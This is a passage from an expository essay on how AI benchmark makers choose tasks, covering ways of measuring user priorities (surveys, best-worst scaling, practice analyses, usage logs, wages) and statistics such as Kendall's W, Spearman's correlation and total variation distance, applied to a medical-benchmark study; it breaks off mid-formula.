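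A task can be difficult for the wrong reason. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, object that a question can be hard to look up without requiring much reasoning. Bercovich rejects tasks that agents fail only because the output format is fiddly. Bercovich thinks the best tasks come from problems someone really had to solve, and that people solve suitable problems every week without realising they would make good tasks. If that is right, benchmark makers can choose difficult tasks without giving up relevance.

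### Comparison with earlier work

To show that a new method beats an old one, a researcher needs to use the same test for both. Creators told Orr and Crawford that peer reviewers expect this even when a benchmark is out of date or flawed. Some also took a high citation count as a sign of quality, though it mostly shows that people have heard of a dataset. Eriksson and colleagues describe how a benchmark can become standard almost by accident, when developers introduce it alongside a new model that becomes popular and other researchers then adopt the test.

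Koch and colleagues measured the resulting concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. If n datasets are in use for a task, and xᵢ is the number of times that papers use dataset i, then

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n · Σᵢ xᵢ)

They multiplied this by n/(n − 1) to correct for small samples. The result is 0 if papers use every dataset equally and 1 if they all use the same one. By 2020 the median was 0.60. Five datasets with 55, 25, 10, 5 and 5 uses would give that figure, with the top two accounting for four-fifths of all uses. After adjusting for the size and age of each research group, concentration rose by about 0.11 between 2015 and 2020, though the rise was less clear in language processing.

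Benchmark makers who want their results to be comparable with an older benchmark's can end up carrying over its choice of tasks. *EvalBuilder* (2026) has language models build a benchmark of about 50 original tasks in 16 hours, which could greatly reduce labour costs. But it instructs them to make the new benchmark rank models much as an existing one does. If the existing benchmark favours models that are good at the wrong things, a new one that reproduces its rankings will too.

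Companies often report different benchmarks from one another when they announce models. Baack and colleagues recorded every benchmark that 11 developers mentioned in announcing 139 model releases in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements. Even the most popular, AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements. These results show that companies are under much less pressure to report comparable scores when they can choose which scores to publish. They don't show that the concentration Koch and colleagues found has gone away, because research papers and company announcements have different purposes.

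### Rewards for high scores

*Utility is in the Eye of the User* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2020) treats leaderboards and practitioners as consumers, using economics to explain why the benefit, or utility, of a model differs between them. A leaderboard's utility depends only on rank, so an accuracy gain that doesn't improve a model's rank adds nothing. Any accuracy gain can help a practitioner, who also cares about cost, speed, fairness, and how well the model handles unfamiliar inputs.

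In an example from Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, a simple method scores 78%, a better one 81%, and a large state-of-the-art model 92%. Some practitioners would be happy with a small, cheap model that scores 85%, but the leaderboard gives researchers little reason to build one. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky wanted leaderboards to report figures such as model size and energy use, and suggested letting visitors choose how much weight to give each metric and re-rank the models.

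The paper was an opinion piece from the GPT-3 period and didn't measure what practitioners wanted. It also acknowledged that people built cheaper models anyway, so leaderboards were never the only incentive. DistilBERT, for example, was 40% smaller than the model it imitated and kept 97% of that model's measured language ability. Still, the paper's reasoning about the qualities of models applies to the choice of tasks, since a developer whose model gets better at code review gains nothing on a leaderboard that tests bug fixing.

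Rewards affect which benchmarks people report as well as which ones they build. One creator told Orr and Crawford that researchers prefer "an easier problem that is more publishable" to a harder and more realistic one. For companies, the reward is partly commercial. Baack and colleagues argue that developers use benchmarks to tell a story of progress. They found that although LiveCodeBench describes itself as a test of coding, developers presented it that way in only 53.7% of the announcements that used it. Other announcements used labels such as reasoning or, in one case, "cost-efficient intelligence".

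Criticism didn't seem to harm a benchmark much either. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. More than 60% of that year's mentions of the test in release announcements came after the report.

### Disagreement about the task itself

Even without these pressures, benchmark makers could still build a test that its users reject, because the two groups may disagree about what the task is. *It Takes Two to Tango* (Subramonian, Daumé and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes this from disagreement about how to measure a task that everyone understands in the same way. Its survey asked 46 practitioners, mostly academic researchers, to rate from 1 to 6 how clearly and consistently the field defined each of eight standard language tasks.

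No task got a 6 from every respondent. Ratings ranged from 2 to 6 for sentiment analysis and for natural language inference, which means judging whether one sentence follows from another. Respondents thought machine translation was better defined, but they had a low opinion of its metrics. A clearer definition would therefore do little for translation benchmarks. For sentiment analysis, a better metric would still leave open whose idea of sentiment to use.

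Subramonian and colleagues also read the papers behind the most popular benchmarks and found that the makers meant to test different skills with the same task. One summarisation benchmark was supposed to test whether models could produce new wording, and another whether they had knowledge from outside the text. Benchmarks can also change how researchers define a task. The original SQuAD arguably led researchers to think of question answering as reading a passage, when they had thought of it as finding information anywhere. Researchers who learn what a task is from a benchmark are unlikely to notice what the benchmark leaves out.

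The survey asked people how clear they thought the definitions were and didn't collect the definitions, so it shows that practitioners perceive disagreement but not how much their definitions differ. It also included few people who only use language systems, and their ideas of a task may differ more.

### Good reasons and mere convenience

Benchmark makers can have good reasons to choose a narrow set of tasks. If a test requires background knowledge, long instructions and a strict output format all at once, a low score could be due to any of them. Bean and colleagues therefore advise makers to isolate the ability they care about. *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (2025) also recommends limits, such as on model size or the amount of data, where these make a comparison fairer or simpler to run.

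Narrow tests can also speed up research. One well-funded institution pays for a dataset, everyone else uses it free, and a group with a new method can quickly find out whether it works. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, puts ImageNet at the centre of the advances in image recognition during the 2010s. But Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues argue that a dominant test leaves no room for ideas that don't suit it.

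Neither reason justifies a broad claim. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a generally valid test of school mathematics. But they think scores have probably risen partly because models saw the questions in training, and they would have liked an analysis of the models' errors. They also want its makers to explain more clearly how far success at these problems reflects general logical reasoning. Humanity's Last Exam is presented as a test of the frontier of human knowledge, but 41% of its questions are mathematical and only 9% come from the humanities and social sciences, so that description needs some other defence.

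Benchmark makers could write down the full range of tasks before looking for data, then list what they left out and why. Readers could then see whether a task was missing because it would make the measurement less clear or because it was expensive or slow to run. The Windows XP task would be listed as too slow to run, a reason unrelated to its importance. Subramonian and colleagues offer a list of questions, including how others might dispute the maker's idea of the task, and want makers to answer them before, during and after construction. Reasons given only at the end are weaker evidence, because people can make almost any choice sound principled.

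It would also help to see what makers do when a constraint disappears. If they left out discharge notes only because no computer could mark them, they should add them once reliable automatic marking exists. Koch and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison of this sort. Language researchers borrowed far less data than vision researchers, possibly because text is easier to obtain and label. If so, researchers build their own datasets when it is practical, and vision researchers did much of their borrowing for convenience. But the language groups were also larger, and Koch and colleagues do not settle what caused the difference.

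For people who rely on a benchmark's score, the effects of task choice matter more than the makers' reasons for it. Tasks chosen for convenience may still be a good sample. To check, researchers could build a small set of the expensive tasks that the benchmark omits, have experts mark the results, and see whether the models that do well on the benchmark also do well on these. If they do, choosing convenient tasks did no harm to the comparison of those models.

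## How can one find out what users rank as important?

Benchmark makers who want to choose tasks by importance must decide whom to ask and what to ask them, and a different question can reverse the ranking. Suppose a hospital is planning a benchmark of five jobs that its doctors might give to an AI system. It asks the doctors how often they do each job, how much harm a bad mistake would do, and whether they would let the system do it. The figures here are invented.

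| Task | Times a week | Harm from a bad mistake (0–10) | Doctors who would hand it over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing visit notes | 80 | 4 | 80% |
| Answering patients' messages | 40 | 3 | 50% |
| Checking prescriptions | 30 | 8 | 40% |
| Filling in insurance forms | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| Diagnosing unusual cases | 2 | 10 | 10% |

Visit notes rank first by frequency, unusual diagnoses by potential harm, and insurance forms by doctors' wish to delegate. Unusual diagnoses rank last on the other two measures. The hospital can't settle which task is most important by measuring more carefully, because the measures capture different things. Frequency matters most if the hospital wants to save time, potential harm if it is worried about patients' safety, and the wish to delegate if it wants to know which tools doctors will adopt.

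### Ratings, rankings and forced choices

The simplest way to measure importance is to have people rate each task separately, perhaps from "not important" to "extremely important". Rating is quick even for a long list, and it can show that people don't much care about anything on it. But people don't have to choose between tasks, so they can call everything important, and ratings tend to bunch near the top. People also use scales differently, so a 4 from one person may mean the same as a 5 from another.

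The importance ratings in Mitts (2025), *An Approach to Grounding AI Model Evaluations in Human-derived Criteria*, are bunched together. Mitts, who works at Meta, interviewed eight people about how they answered questions on short videos from a benchmark called Perception Test, and drew six reasoning skills from their accounts. In a survey of 1,515 people, between 58% and 77% rated each skill very or extremely important, either for themselves or for an AI model. Memorising and prioritising were rated highest, about a percentage point apart. The order depended heavily on which questions people had in mind. When people considered a different video benchmark, OpenEQA, the highest-rated skills were telling objects apart (83%) and using context (80%), although using context had been near the bottom for Perception Test.

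Most people also have little idea what skills a model needs. *Report of the Study Group on Assessment and Evaluation* (Crouch, Gaizauskas and Netter, 1995), written for the European Commission, distinguished tasks that users can see from tasks hidden inside a system. Someone using translation software cares about the original text and its translation, but doesn't know or care how the software parses the grammar. Researchers who survey users about importance should therefore ask about translation, and leave engineers to work out how much parsing contributes to it.

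Asking people to put all the tasks in order prevents them from rating everything highly. Long lists are hard to order, because 5 tasks involve 10 pairwise comparisons and 30 tasks involve 435, so people often know what belongs at the top and bottom but order the middle almost arbitrarily. A ranking also doesn't show how far apart the tasks are. Insurance forms, visit notes and patients' messages rank first, second and third by the wish to delegate them, but the first two are 10 percentage points apart and the last two are 30 apart.

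In best-worst scaling, respondents see four or five tasks at a time and pick the most and the least important. With four tasks, those two picks settle five of the six possible comparisons. Showing each of 20 tasks three times takes only 15 sets of four. A simple way to score a task is to subtract the number of times people picked it as least important from the number of times they picked it as most important, then divide by the number of times they saw it. If people saw a task 300 times, and picked it as most important 150 times and least important 30 times, it would score 0.4. The method separates tasks that would get similar ratings on a rating scale, but the scores are only relative, so some tasks would come out on top even if all 20 were trivial.

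Researchers can ask people to divide a fixed budget among items to measure how much more important they find one item than another, as well as how they rank them. *Cutting the research pie* used this kind of approach to find out what research people wanted into the psychological and social problems of adults with blood cancers. Patients, carers and health professionals produced similar rankings but weighted some items differently. For example, professionals gave more to evaluating psychological therapies, and patients gave more to identifying people at risk of distress.

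### How licensing exams choose their content

With any of these methods, people can only judge the tasks on the list. Makers of licensing exams take particular care over the list, because they may have to defend it to candidates whose careers depend on the result. They usually begin with a practice analysis, a systematic study of what people in the job do. A panel of practitioners lists the tasks, and a larger sample then rates how often they do each one and how critical it is, meaning how much harm could follow from doing it badly. The exam's makers combine the two ratings into a weight, and another panel uses the weights to write a test plan that sets the number of questions for each area. The National Council of State Boards of Nursing, which develops the American nurse licensing exam, surveys newly licensed nurses about every three years for this purpose.

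One way to combine the ratings is to multiply them. In the hospital example, visit notes get 80 × 4 = 320, prescriptions 240, messages 120, unusual diagnoses 20 and insurance forms 10, for a total of 710. A 100-question exam with these weights would have 45 questions on notes, 34 on prescriptions and only 3 on unusual diagnoses.

The result depends on the rating scale as well as on the job. Practice analyses often ask about frequency on a short scale, which shrinks the differences between tasks. Suppose the same doctors rate frequency from 1 to 5, giving notes a 5, messages and prescriptions a 4, forms a 3 and unusual diagnoses a 1. Multiplying by harm now gives prescriptions 42 questions, notes 26 and unusual diagnoses 13, so prescriptions overtake notes even though the doctors' work hasn't changed. Multiplication also assumes that a harm rating of 8 means twice as much harm as a 4, which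 few doctors would have meant. A benchmark maker using this method would do well to settle on the scales and the formula before seeing any ratings.

Experts can also check a test after someone has written the items. In 1975 the industrial psychologist C. H. Lawshe proposed that each member of a panel should judge whether the knowledge or skill in an item is essential to the job, useful but not essential, or unnecessary. The content validity ratio for the item is then

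CVR = (nₑ − N/2) / (N/2)

where N is the number of panellists and nₑ is the number who answer "essential". If 8 out of 10 doctors call checking prescriptions essential, the ratio is (8 − 5)/5 = 0.6. It would be 0 if half of them did, and −1 if none did.

A given ratio is stronger evidence of agreement when it comes from a larger panel. A ratio of 0.6 from ten people means that eight said "essential". If all ten had decided by tossing a coin, eight or more would say "essential" about 5% of the time, so this is borderline evidence. The same ratio from 40 people means that 32 said "essential", and coin-tossing would produce at least 32 only about once in 11,000 attempts.

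Lawshe's ratio has limitations that matter for benchmarks. It counts "useful" the same as "unnecessary", and it gives a score of 1 to every item that the whole panel calls essential, however much those items differ in importance. It also covers only the items already in the benchmark. If a panel of engineers called every bug-fixing task in a Python benchmark essential, each task would get a perfect ratio even if the benchmark contained no code review.

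### How patients and clinicians agree on priorities

The James Lind Alliance, a British initiative, brings together patients, carers and clinicians concerned with one condition, such as asthma or stroke, to agree on what medical researchers should study. It starts with an open question rather than a fixed list. *Patients', clinicians' and the research communities' priorities for treatment research* (Crowe, Fenton and colleagues, 2015) describes the procedure.

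The partnership for a condition first sends out a survey asking what questions people want research to answer. An information specialist merges similar questions, and the partnership removes any that an up-to-date evidence review has already answered. The remaining questions go to an online vote, usually for one or two months, which cuts them to 30 or fewer. Patients, carers and clinicians then meet at a workshop, where small groups discuss and rank the shortlist. Organisers add up the ranks across groups, and the next round starts from the combined order. People move between groups at least once. After up to three rounds, everyone meets to agree on a final ten.

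Discussion lets people learn things that a questionnaire wouldn't tell them. A doctor may not know how much a symptom bothers patients, and a patient may not know that a treatment is risky. But the workshop itself also affects the final list. Neutral facilitators try to give everyone equal time, but they also use the deadline to push groups towards agreement. People who are too ill or too busy to attend don't take part in the final ranking.

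Crowe and colleagues compared the types of treatment in the priorities of the first 14 partnerships, completed between 2007 and 2013, with those in random samples of trials that recruited patients in the UK and were registered between 2003 and 2012. Drugs, vaccines and similar products made up 18% of the treatments in the priorities, 37% of those in non-commercial trials and 86% of those in commercial trials. A broad group that included education, psychological therapy, exercise and social care made up 59%, 32% and 3% respectively, according to the corrected figures in their erratum (2015).

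These figures show a large difference between the kinds of treatment people wanted studied and the kinds researchers were testing. They don't show that researchers ignored the partnerships, since most of the trials came too early to respond to them. The registry may also miss studies of non-drug treatments that weren't trials, and a drug trial can still answer a question that patients care about. *Assessing the extent to which current clinical research is consistent with patient priorities*, which concerns people on or near dialysis, made a closer comparison by checking research against specific priorities. Only about 20% of the research addressed any of the top ten priorities, and four of the ten got almost no attention.

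Crowe and colleagues suggest reasons for the mismatch that benchmark makers would recognize. Drug trials are usually easier to design and interpret than trials of therapy or social care. Some questions also never occur to researchers. The head of a British group of respiratory researchers said that without the partnership, nobody would have identified the enthusiasm for studying breathing exercises in asthma. A trial of these exercises later got funding.

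### What usage logs count

Workshops and surveys are slow, and people may misremember how they spend their time. Companies that run chatbots can count real requests instead. The 2025 paper *How People Use ChatGPT*, by OpenAI's economists and David Deming of Harvard, drew on 1.5 million conversations, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. The United Nations University reports in *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* that practical guidance made up 29% of messages, seeking information 24%, writing 24% and programming 4.2%.

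OpenAI now publishes such figures regularly, using a language model to classify a million consumer messages a month. Rijo's *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (2026) reports that in September 2026 practical guidance still led with 28.1% of requests, while writing had fallen to 21.4% and coding help made up 4.6%. Rijo's *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (2026) reports that the share of requests related to work fell from 51.6% to 32.2% over the same period. A benchmark weighted by the 2024 figures would already be out of date. The data also leave out business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so they understate professional use.

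The *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), part of Anthropic's main series of usage studies, classified conversations in the company's chat product and in Cowork, its agent for general office work, by what the user got out of them. Explanations made up 17%, documents and reports 15%, and guidance 11%, while code and other technical work made up about a sixth. Anthropic's 2025 index classified conversations by task and found that coding made up 36% of Claude chatbot use, more than eight times the share of programming in the ChatGPT paper. The two companies used different categories, but much of the gap is probably because programmers were drawn to Claude. Neither figure shows how AI users in general rank tasks.

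The order also depends on the task taxonomy, the list of categories into which researchers sort requests. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* follows tens of thousands of Americans who volunteered their ChatGPT conversations. It sorts the conversations into 28 subjects, and health came first, at about one conversation in ten. OpenAI's seven main topics have no separate category for health, so health questions are spread among the seven. When OpenAI sorted Americans' work requests by O\*NET's work activities instead, making decisions came first at 21.6%, according to Rijo's *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (2026).

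Small differences in counting can change the ranking. OpenAI counts messages and Anthropic counts conversations, so a person who sends ten messages about a bug in one conversation counts ten times in OpenAI's data and once in Anthropic's. The sampling dates also matter. On April 14, 2026, the day before the American tax deadline, tax questions were eight times as common on Claude as on an average day in May. Anthropic used to sample a single week for each report, and its March 2026 edition covered February 5 to 12, too early to capture this increase.

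### Why logs miss what models do badly

A request reaches the log only if a person has a task and also thinks the AI system is worth trying. The number of requests is therefore

requests = times the task comes up × share of those times that people turn to AI

In the hospital example, a doctor checks 30 prescriptions and fills in 10 insurance forms a week. Suppose doctors distrust the system with prescriptions and use it for only 10% of them, but for 80% of the forms. The log would show three prescription checks and eight forms. A ranking based on this log would put forms first, although prescriptions come up three times as often and matter far more. If developers then built benchmarks around the log, they would have less reason to make the system better at checking prescriptions, and doctors would keep avoiding it for that task.

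The best evidence for this effect comes from science. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) examined about 207,000 research sessions, and Anthropic also surveyed 528 scientists about which activities mattered most to their results. The scientists put generating ideas and hypotheses first and gathering data second. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) gives these shares of use beside Anthropic's estimates of how researchers spend their time:

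| Activity | Claude sessions | Claude Code sessions | Researchers' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 33.7% | 48.1% | 27.6% |
| Data gathering | 11.5% | 11.9% | 28.6% |
| Ideas and hypotheses | 4.2% | 2.1% | 7.1% |

Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent. So the activity scientists ranked first made up a very small share of use, even allowing for how little time it takes.

Anthropic also rated how well AI could do each research task. Tasks in the top fifth of these ratings appeared about twice as often on Claude, and four times as often on Claude Code, as expected from the time that researchers spent on them. Tasks in the bottom fifth hardly appeared, according to a Korean summary of the study, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026). However, the bottom fifth included most of the physical tasks, which a chatbot can't do, and the ratings came from a language model. The pattern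 therefore supports the general point but may be weaker evidence about tasks that a model could attempt but would do badly.

The low share of idea generation has possible explanations besides poor performance. Anthropic suggests that some scientists prefer to think up their own ideas, and that ideas often come up in sessions labelled as something else. The survey was also limited because its respondents were mainly active AI users in the life and health sciences. The order is different again in other companies' logs. In Liao, Shan and Chatterji's *Science at the Frontier* (2026), reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's scientific messages to ChatGPT.

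A survey used alongside chatbot logs can reveal needs that nobody has yet brought to a chatbot. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, combined 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini and a survey of over 600 scientists. The scientists reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and substantial demand for ways to verify AI output. A count of requests could easily miss both, because scientists don't write a prompt each time a hypothesis has to wait for a laboratory.

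Logs can also exaggerate how often a task comes up, because a user who keeps retrying a task the model gets wrong adds to the message count each time. Recording whether people came back with the same kind of task after a failure would help distinguish repeated attempts from wider demand.

### Wages and the wish to delegate

Researchers can use labour statistics to rank tasks without relying on anyone's opinion or on what AI can do. They can estimate what employers spend on a task by multiplying the number of people who do it by the hours each spends on it and by their hourly wage. Editors in the United States earn about $37 an hour and marketing managers about $80, according to Anthropic's June 2026 index. If 1,000 editors each spend 10 hours a week checking drafts, employers spend $370,000 a week on that task. If 500 marketing managers each spend 5 hours a week planning campaigns, employers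 spend $200,000, so checking drafts ranks higher despite the lower wage.

This method measures the cost of work, which can differ a lot from its importance. An editor earns the same wage for removing a libel as for fixing a comma. Wages also depend on how scarce a worker's skills are, so the method can rank the care of elderly people below work that few would miss. It also leaves out unpaid activity. By OpenAI's count, 67.8% of consumer requests to ChatGPT in September 2026 had nothing to do with work, and a benchmark maker could not use wages to find out how much those requests mattered.

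Researchers can also ask people which tasks they would like to hand over to AI, as the WORKBank survey of American workers did. The answers help developers decide what to build and, unlike logs, can reveal demand for something that doesn't exist yet. But people often want to hand over work because it is tedious. In a survey for the June 2026 index, Anthropic asked Claude users what they hoped an economy shaped by AI would look like in ten years. Just over half hoped AI would take over the tedious parts of their jobs, and more than half also wanted to keep meaningful work or collaborate with AI on it.

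When few users want to delegate a task, their preference is harder to interpret. In the hospital example, only 10% of doctors would hand over unusual diagnoses. They may enjoy diagnosis, think AI is bad at it, or worry about losing their jobs, and each reason has different consequences for a benchmark. If doctors think AI is bad at diagnosis, a good test might change their minds. If they enjoy it, developers may have little reason to automate it, but a hospital would still want to test a system that some doctors will consult anyway. Surveys therefore need to ask users for their reasons as well as their preferences.

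### Whether a group has a shared ranking

Each of these methods can end in an average order for the whole group, even if its members disagree completely. Kendall's W, also known as the coefficient of concordance, measures how far they agree. Suppose m people each rank the same n tasks without ties. Add up the ranks that each task receives, subtract the average of these totals from each one, then square the differences and add them to get S. Then

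W = 12·S / (m²·(n³ − n))

W is 1 if everyone gives the same order and 0 if every task has the same total.

Suppose four doctors from the hospital rank the five tasks by importance:

| Task | Doctor A | Doctor B | Doctor C | Doctor D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit notes | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 11 |
| Patients' messages | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 13 |
| Prescriptions | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 11 |
| Insurance forms | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 12 |
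| Unusual diagnoses | 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 13 |

The average total is 12, so S = 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 4, and W = 48/1,920 = 0.025. The doctors have no shared ranking. The average puts insurance forms in the middle, where no doctor placed them. But A and B agree closely, and so do C and D, with a W of 0.95 for each pair. A and B seem to be thinking about harm to patients, and C and D about paperwork. The hospital could report two rankings, or find out whether the doctors understood the question differently. Choosing which ranking should count is a question of ethics and policy as well as measurement.

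W also gives the average rank correlation between members of the group. A rank correlation is a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two orderings agree, and its average over all pairs of members is (m·W − 1)/(m − 1). For the four doctors, this average is −0.3, because the disagreement between the two camps outweighs the agreement within them.

A statistically significant W can still be tiny, because significance shows only that the group isn't ordering the tasks purely at random. The usual test multiplies W by m(n − 1) and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution. If 500 people rank five tasks and W is only 0.02, the test statistic is 40, far above the 9.5 needed for significance at the 5% level. Yet the average correlation between two people would be about 0.02, so you could predict almost nothing about one person's ranking from another's.

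The timing of the rankings also matters. Rankings collected after a workshop like those of the James Lind Alliance would probably give a high W, because the participants would have spent the day negotiating an order. To find out whether patients and clinicians already agreed, organisers would need to collect private rankings before the discussion starts.

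## How do you test whether research focus follows users' rankings?

To test whether research focus follows users' rankings, researchers list tasks, find out how important users think each one is, count the benchmarks for each, and check how closely the counts match users' views. The difficult part is deciding which tasks to list and which benchmarks belong to each one. When the list has only a dozen or so tasks, one of these decisions can change the result substantially.

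### Putting benchmarks and ratings on the same list

Researchers should settle the task taxonomy before they look at any counts, because if they adjust the categories after seeing the results, they may unintentionally produce the mismatch they expected. They also shouldn't take the categories from existing benchmarks, because then they can't discover a task that has no benchmark. Wang and colleagues, for example, built their taxonomy from human occupations alone so that existing agent benchmarks couldn't influence it.

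Researchers should also decide in advance how to measure importance, whether to count benchmarks, items or papers, and which tasks are in scope. To help banks choose models, Hudson (2026) sorted 452 public benchmarks into O\*NET's 41 general work activities in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*. The physical and managerial activities had no public benchmarks. Whether the lack of benchmarks for physical activities counts as neglect depends on whether the study covers all human work or only work a language model could do.

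The next step is to assign benchmarks and importance ratings to the categories. Many benchmarks fit more than one category. Hudson made 1,750 assignments, or nearly four per benchmark, and counted each benchmark in full every time. MMLU alone counts towards three activities, including judging the qualities of objects, services or people. Full counting may be reasonable for scoring models on each activity, which was Hudson's aim, but in a measure of research focus it gives a broad benchmark several times the weight of a narrow one. Researchers can avoid this by giving each benchmark a total weight of one and dividing that weight among the benchmark's categories.

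Someone then has to check the assignments. Usually two people classify the same sample independently and report how often they agree. Wang and colleagues did this for 90 examples that a language model had classified, with about 90% agreement. Consistent errors matter more than random ones. If a classifier always files discharge notes under "processing information", documentation will look neglected even if many benchmarks cover it. Moving the disputed benchmarks to their other plausible category helps show whether the result depends on how they were classified.

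Finally, researchers calculate the agreement and estimate its uncertainty, often with the bootstrap. They draw a new sample at random from the survey respondents, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and recalculate the agreement. After a few thousand repetitions, the spread of results indicates how much the agreement depends on who happened to answer. They can resample the benchmarks in the same way.

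### Measures of agreement

Suppose the hospital from the earlier examples has built a 200-item benchmark. The hospital measures each task's importance by multiplying how often doctors do it by the harm a bad mistake would cause. The figures are again invented, and the ratios in the last column come from the unrounded shares.

| Task | Share of importance | Items | Share of items | Representation ratio |
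|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing visit notes | 45% | 24 | 12% | 0.27 |
| Checking prescriptions | 34% | 60 | 30% | 0.89 |
| Answering patients' messages | 17% | 16 | 8% | 0.47 |
| Diagnosing unusual cases | 3% | 100 | 50% | 17.75 |
| Filling in insurance forms | 1% | 0 | 0% | 0 |

Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of the tasks by importance with their order by number of items. If d is the difference between a task's two ranks and n is the number of tasks, then

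ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n·(n² − 1))

Visit notes rank first by importance and third by items, so their d is 2. The other differences, going down the table, are 0, 1, 3 and 0. The squared differences add up to 14, so ρ = 1 − 84/120 = 0.3. If tasks tie, each gets the average of the ranks they occupy, and ρ is then the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks.

The representation ratio is a task's share of benchmark effort divided by its share of importance. Visit notes have a ratio of 0.27, so they get about a quarter of the items they would get if items were allocated in proportion to importance. Unusual diagnoses have a ratio of nearly 18.

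Total variation distance combines the gaps into one number. If bᵢ is a task's share of benchmark effort and pᵢ is its share of importance, then

TVD = ½·Σ|bᵢ − pᵢ|

It is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if all the effort goes to tasks of no importance. Here it is 0.47, so the hospital would have to replace 47% of its items to make the two columns match.

The ratio and the distance require importance to be measured in shares, such as shares of hours, money or a divided budget. A rating scale doesn't provide shares, but Spearman's correlation still works with ratings because it needs only an order. However, it can be a perfect 1 even when one task gets 90% of the items.

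The hospital's result also depends on how it measures importance. The correlation would be 1 if importance were measured by potential harm alone, −0.3 by frequency alone, and −0.9 by doctors' willingness to hand the task over. Someone who tried all three measures and reported only one could present either a perfect positive correlation or a strong negative one from the same 200 items.

### Medical benchmarks in 2020

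Blagec, Kraiger and colleagues (2022) made an early comparison of this kind for AI benchmarks in *Benchmark datasets driving artificial intelligence development fail to capture the needs of medical professionals*. In November 2020 they searched a medical database and a repository of computer-science papers for datasets used in medical language processing. They also looked through the websites of research competitions. They catalogued 450 datasets and counted 205 of them as benchmarks because researchers could get the data and there was a clear method of evaluation.

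Two of the researchers, both physicians, then judged which benchmarks were relevant to clinical work. Of the 135 they found relevant, only 18 represented tasks that clinicians do, such as finding literature that bears on a patient's case. The other 117 tested technical steps that might be useful inside a medical system, such as classifying clinical text.

To find out what clinicians wanted, Blagec and colleagues used a survey from *Towards better healthcare* (Frühwirt and Duckworth, 2019). It asked 150 healthcare practitioners to rate how desirable it would be to fully automate each of their work activities, from 1 (very undesirable) to 4 (very desirable). Frühwirt and Duckworth then used a statistical model to estimate a desirability score for each of 191 activities from the 2,278 ratings and O\*NET's descriptions of the skills and knowledge that each occupation needs.

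Blagec and colleagues kept the activities that doctors commonly perform and that language technology might help with. They then counted the benchmarks directly relevant to each. These are the 15 activities with the highest scores:

| Activity | Desirability of automation | Directly relevant benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Writing reports | 3.71 | 3 |
| Entering patient data | 3.58 | 0 |
| Developing treatment plans | 3.58 | 0 |
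| Preparing official documents | 3.44 | 0 |
| Verifying patient information | 3.34 | 0 |
| Scheduling appointments | 3.29 | 0 |
| Processing bills | 3.23 | 0 |
| Informing colleagues about patients | 3.23 | 0 |
| Preparing scientific reports | 3.22 | 0 |
| Checking that work meets standards | 3.22 | 0 |
| Reviewing professional literature | 3.17 | 4 |
| Ordering supplies | 3.11 | 0 |
| Processing paperwork | 3.08 | 0 |
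| Gathering patients' histories | 3.07 | 1 |
| Processing medical images | 3.03 | 9 |

Blagec and colleagues concluded that benchmarks did not cover most activities that clinicians wanted help with, and that routine documentation and administration were especially neglected. The table supports this, since 11 of the 15 activities had no directly relevant benchmark, including six of the seven they classed as administrative.

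It is harder to say whether benchmark makers were following clinicians' order of preference. Ranked by number of benchmarks, medical images come first, followed by literature, reports and patients' histories, and the eleven activities with none share an average rank of 10. Spearman's correlation with the order of desirability is then −0.34. To get a rough 95% interval, we can convert the correlation r into

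z = ½·ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

then add and subtract 1.96/√(n − 3), and convert the two results back into correlations. With 15 activities, the interval runs from −0.73 to 0.21.

The estimate is negative because most benchmarks were for activities near the bottom of the list. But randomly shuffling the benchmark counts among the 15 activities would give a correlation at least this far from zero about one time in five, so there is little reason to think that benchmark makers systematically preferred what clinicians wanted least. The interval is evidence against a close match between the two rankings, at least within this list.

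Removing a single activity can change the correlation a lot. Without medical images it would be −0.13, and without report writing it would be −0.63. Classifying a few benchmarks differently can change it just as much. The three benchmarks counted under report writing are presumably those in which a model describes radiology or pathology images, since the catalogue contains exactly three of those. If Blagec and colleagues had counted them under medical images instead, the correlation would have been −0.62.

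Total variation distance gives a clearer result. It is 0.74 if we treat the 15 activities as equally important, which is reasonable because their desirability scores are so close. Some of that distance arises because 17 benchmarks can't spread evenly over 15 activities. If each benchmark had been assigned to an activity at random, the distance would have averaged about 0.35. The real benchmarks were much more concentrated, although some were annual rounds of the same competition, so they weren't 17 independent decisions.

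Public benchmarks may also misrepresent what researchers were working on. Only about half of the 450 datasets were available to outsiders, even on request. Blagec and colleagues point out that applied clinical research often uses a hospital's own records, which privacy rules make hard to share. Some teams may therefore have worked on billing or data entry without releasing a benchmark. The survey included dentists, surgeons and psychologists but no radiologists or pathologists, although more than half of the benchmarks in the table concern medical images.

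All of this describes the field before ChatGPT. A count made today would include newer collections such as MedHELM and would look different.

### What fifteen activities can't show

Fifteen is a very small number for a correlation. Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a relationship if it exists, which is called 80% power. At the usual 5% significance level, the number of categories they need is about

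n = 3 + (2.8/z)²

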